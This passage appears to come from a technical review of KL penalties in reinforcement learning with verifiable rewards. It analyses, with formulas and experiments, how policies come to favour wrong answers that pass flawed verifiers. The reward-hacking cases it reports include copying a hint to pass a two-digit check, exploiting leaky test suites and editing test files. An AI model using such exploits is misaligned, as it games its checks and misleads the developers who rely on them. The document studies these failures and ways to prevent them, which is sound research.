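Several teams have removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting it. *TACLer* (2026) drops the penalty to let the policy improve more freely, on the grounds that this doesn't make training less stable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it to save memory, because two H100 GPUs could not hold both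 the policy and the reference model.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Think Twice* (2025), which trains a reward model that reasons before it scores, keeps it, also for stability. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy trained without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

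None of these reasons depends on how often the verifier is wrong. DAPO's developers deal with reward hacking separately, by scoring answers with a rule instead of a reward model. Using a rule weakens one of the original motives for the penalty, since a rule doesn't extrapolate from labelers' comparisons. That motive remains when the verifier is a neural network. In the math runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the KL penalty raised accuracy when an AI judge checked the answers but not when a rule did.

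### Accepted answers keep their relative odds

Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers to a prompt with probability g, and wrong answers that pass with probability h. Suppose also that the verifier accepts every correct answer. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by exp(1/β)/Z and of each rejected answer by 1/Z, where

Z = 1 − (g + h) + (g + h)·exp(1/β).

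The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

[h·exp(1/β)/Z] / [(g + h)·exp(1/β)/Z] = h/(g + h).

Both β and Z cancel, so this share is the same under the best policy as under the reference at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the result as a filter that gives accepted answers more total probability without changing their proportions. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to answers that pass, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the filtered model.

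Suppose the verifier accepts only two answers to a prompt: the correct one, which the reference policy gives 20% of the time, and a wrong one, which it gives 5% of the time.

| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (reference) | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 20% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% | 20% | 0.47 |
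| 0.25 | 75.8% | 19.0% | 5.2% | 20% | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.01% | 20% | 1.38 |

With the three summaries, true reward peaked at a moderate β, then fell as β decreased further and the policy favored the broken summary. Here accuracy keeps rising as β falls, because the wrong answer can tie with the correct one but never outscore it. A larger β therefore never makes the best policy more accurate. This holds even if the verifier also rejects some correct answers, as long as accepted answers are correct more often than rejected ones.

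The filter keeps rare exploits rare on problems the model can solve. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers is gibberish that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, gibberish makes up 0.05% of accepted answers at every β. But if it never solves the problem, only the gibberish passes, and at β = 0.1 the best policy writes it 69% of the time.

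Pooling answers across prompts can make the policy appear to amplify the reference's errors when it only inherits them. Suppose the reference passes the check on an easy prompt 90% of the time, with 2% of those passing answers wrong, and on a hard prompt 10% of the time, with half of them wrong. Overall, 6.8% of its passing answers are wrong. As β approaches zero, the policy passes on both prompts every time and the overall figure rises to 26%, although the share for each prompt hasn't changed. Li and colleagues avoid this by computing the share for each prompt and then averaging.

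Dymetman suggests choosing β by the acceptance rate it should produce. If the reference passes with probability a and the target is μ, the formula is

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − a)/a)].

A target pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 when the reference policy passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 when it passes half the time. Expressing β as a target pass rate makes it easier to interpret, but that rate still includes wrong answers that pass the check.

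### When training misses the optimum

The filter result describes the best policy under the penalty, and training may end somewhere else. Without a penalty, two accepted answers don't keep their odds even on a single prompt. If each answer has its own adjustable score, exact gradient ascent changes the log odds of answer 1 against answer 2 at the rate

(π₁ − π₂)·(1 − acceptance rate),

so whichever answer is more common gains on the other. In the example above, the correct answer starts ahead, and by the time acceptance reaches 99% the wrong share has fallen from 20% to about 2%. If the two answers had started with each other's probabilities, the wrong share would have risen from 80% to about 98%.

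A policy trained with a small β can also collapse onto a few accepted answers. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write sequences of three tokens, with a verifier that accepted the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens matched. The model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to just one of them. A model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when β was small. Dymetman's verifier made no mistakes, but with an imperfect one, the same process could settle on a wrong answer that is easy to produce.

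### Wrong answers accepted on few prompts or many

Li and colleagues studied a departure from the filter that arises because one network answers every prompt. Their task was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. Every answer was a two-digit string, so they could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. In some runs each prompt had its own wrong string, and in others all 64 prompts shared one. The verifier's overall error rate was the same in both cases.

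The starting model, a small transformer, was correct 44% of the time, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. The researchers then trained it without a KL penalty. When each wrong string passed on only one prompt, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong string passed on every prompt, that share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%.

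The difference comes from shared parameters. Training on a prompt that accepts a wrong string tends to make the model more likely to give that string on all prompts, and training on one that rejects it tends to have the opposite effect. If only one prompt accepts a string, training on the other 63 therefore tends to make it less likely. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts that accepted a string no longer mattered.

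The learning rate also affects whether the wrong share ends above or below its starting value. When one string was accepted on every prompt, the ten runs at the chosen learning rate ended with wrong shares between 2% and 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting value. At three times that learning rate, all ten runs ended above the starting value, and the average wrong share rose to about 73%. At still higher learning rates, even strings accepted on a single prompt became more common.

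Li and colleagues then tested a KL penalty in the runs where each wrong string passed on one prompt. Without the penalty, training had reduced the share of passing answers that were wrong. Raising β to 0.3 returned that share to its inherited value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Roughly two-thirds of the loss came from wrong answers that passed, since accuracy would have been about 87% if every answer had passed and the wrong share were at its inherited value. The rest came from answers the verifier rejected.

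The penalty should be more useful when the same wrong string passes the check on every prompt. Li and colleagues tested this too, but they plot the accuracies without giving the numbers. They also used only the lower learning rate, at which the average rise in the wrong share was within its margin of error, so there was little for a penalty to prevent. The higher rate would be a better test, because accuracy there could be at most about 27% without a penalty and would be roughly 80% if β = 0.3 again restored the inherited share.

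Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. They hypothesize that this might explain why earlier studies disagree about whether RLVR amplifies hacking. In the leaky test suites that Chuyifei Zhang examined, each mistake was specific to one task, and training didn't amplify them. Khalifa and colleagues found that training did amplify editing the test file, an exploit that works on every task.

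Their last experiment compared two repairs to a verifier. One removed a single wrong string that the verifier accepted on all 64 prompts, and the other removed 64 wrong strings that it accepted on one prompt each. Both repairs eliminated the same number of mistakes, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. These effects may be smaller in language models, because the network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had deliberately taught it the wrong answers beforehand.

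### A verifier that checks only two digits

Moya and colleagues observed a much larger shift in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. A correct answer has all 12 digits right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint that began with wrong digits and ended with the right two, so copying it was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

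After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct, down from 30.5%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and all five runs showed the same pattern. The KL coefficient was zero, so the experiment shows what can happen without a penalty but doesn't test whether one would have helped.

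A KL penalty might well have helped. At the same acceptance rate, a policy that kept the starting policy's proportion of wrong answers among those that pass would have been correct about 44% of the time. Copying the hint works on every prompt, and wrong answers that pass were already more common than correct ones at the start, at 39.1% against 30.5%. Without a penalty, both conditions favor the wrong answers during training.

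An argument in the paper's appendix helps to estimate how strong the penalty would have to be. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalized objective, so if training starts from the reference policy, β·KL can't exceed the rise in acceptance, which was about 0.30. Raising the probability of wrong accepted answers from 39.1% to 97.2% takes a KL of at least 0.8 nats. Exact training with β above about 0.37 therefore could not have ended at such a policy. At β = 0.1, the limit on KL is about 3 nats, so the argument doesn't rule out such a policy.

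Moya and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the ordinary training record can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones. Two cases can have the same prompts, model and verifier, even though every accepted answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically in both, because the verifier accepts the same answers. Any adjustment that makes wrong accepted answers rarer in one case therefore makes correct answers rarer in the other. The theorem covers the KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference. A penalty can still work on a particular task, and knowledge of the task may exclude one of the two cases.

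Moya and colleagues add information by auditing some accepted answers for correctness. They use the audits to estimate which change to the network's weights would most increase the probability of wrong accepted answers. They remove the part of that change that would alter the acceptance rate, then move the weights in the direction opposite to what remains. As long as the acceptance rate stays the same, correct accepted answers increase by as much as wrong ones decrease. They call the goal selective control, meaning that wrong accepted answers become rarer while correct answers do not.

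When the researchers audited every accepted answer, correctness on the digit task reached 97.2%. When they audited a random quarter, or about 72 answers per run, it reached 95.2%. Without the step that preserves acceptance, the figures were 98.4% and 96.1%, although correctness rose more slowly at first, so the audits contributed more to final accuracy than that step did. A program supplied perfect audit labels for this task. Audits of real code or proofs would take more work and contain mistakes.

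### Estimating where the verifier is wrong

A conservative reward would give an accepted answer less credit the more doubtful its correctness was. This requires an estimate of that doubt, which neither a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 nor the KL penalty provides. In the worst-case reading of the penalty, the adversary lowers each answer's reward at the optimum by U(y) − β·log Z. This reduction is the same for a correct answer and a wrong one that passes, because U is 1 for both.

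Even rough knowledge of the verifier's mistakes would change the odds between the two answers. Suppose audits of similar answers suggest that the correct answer in the earlier example has a 90% chance of being right, and the wrong one a 30% chance. If training uses these probabilities as rewards with β = 0.25, the best policy favors the correct answer by about 44 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the wrong answer's share falls from 20% to 2.2%. With the verifier's original rewards, that share would stay at 20% whatever β the developer chose.
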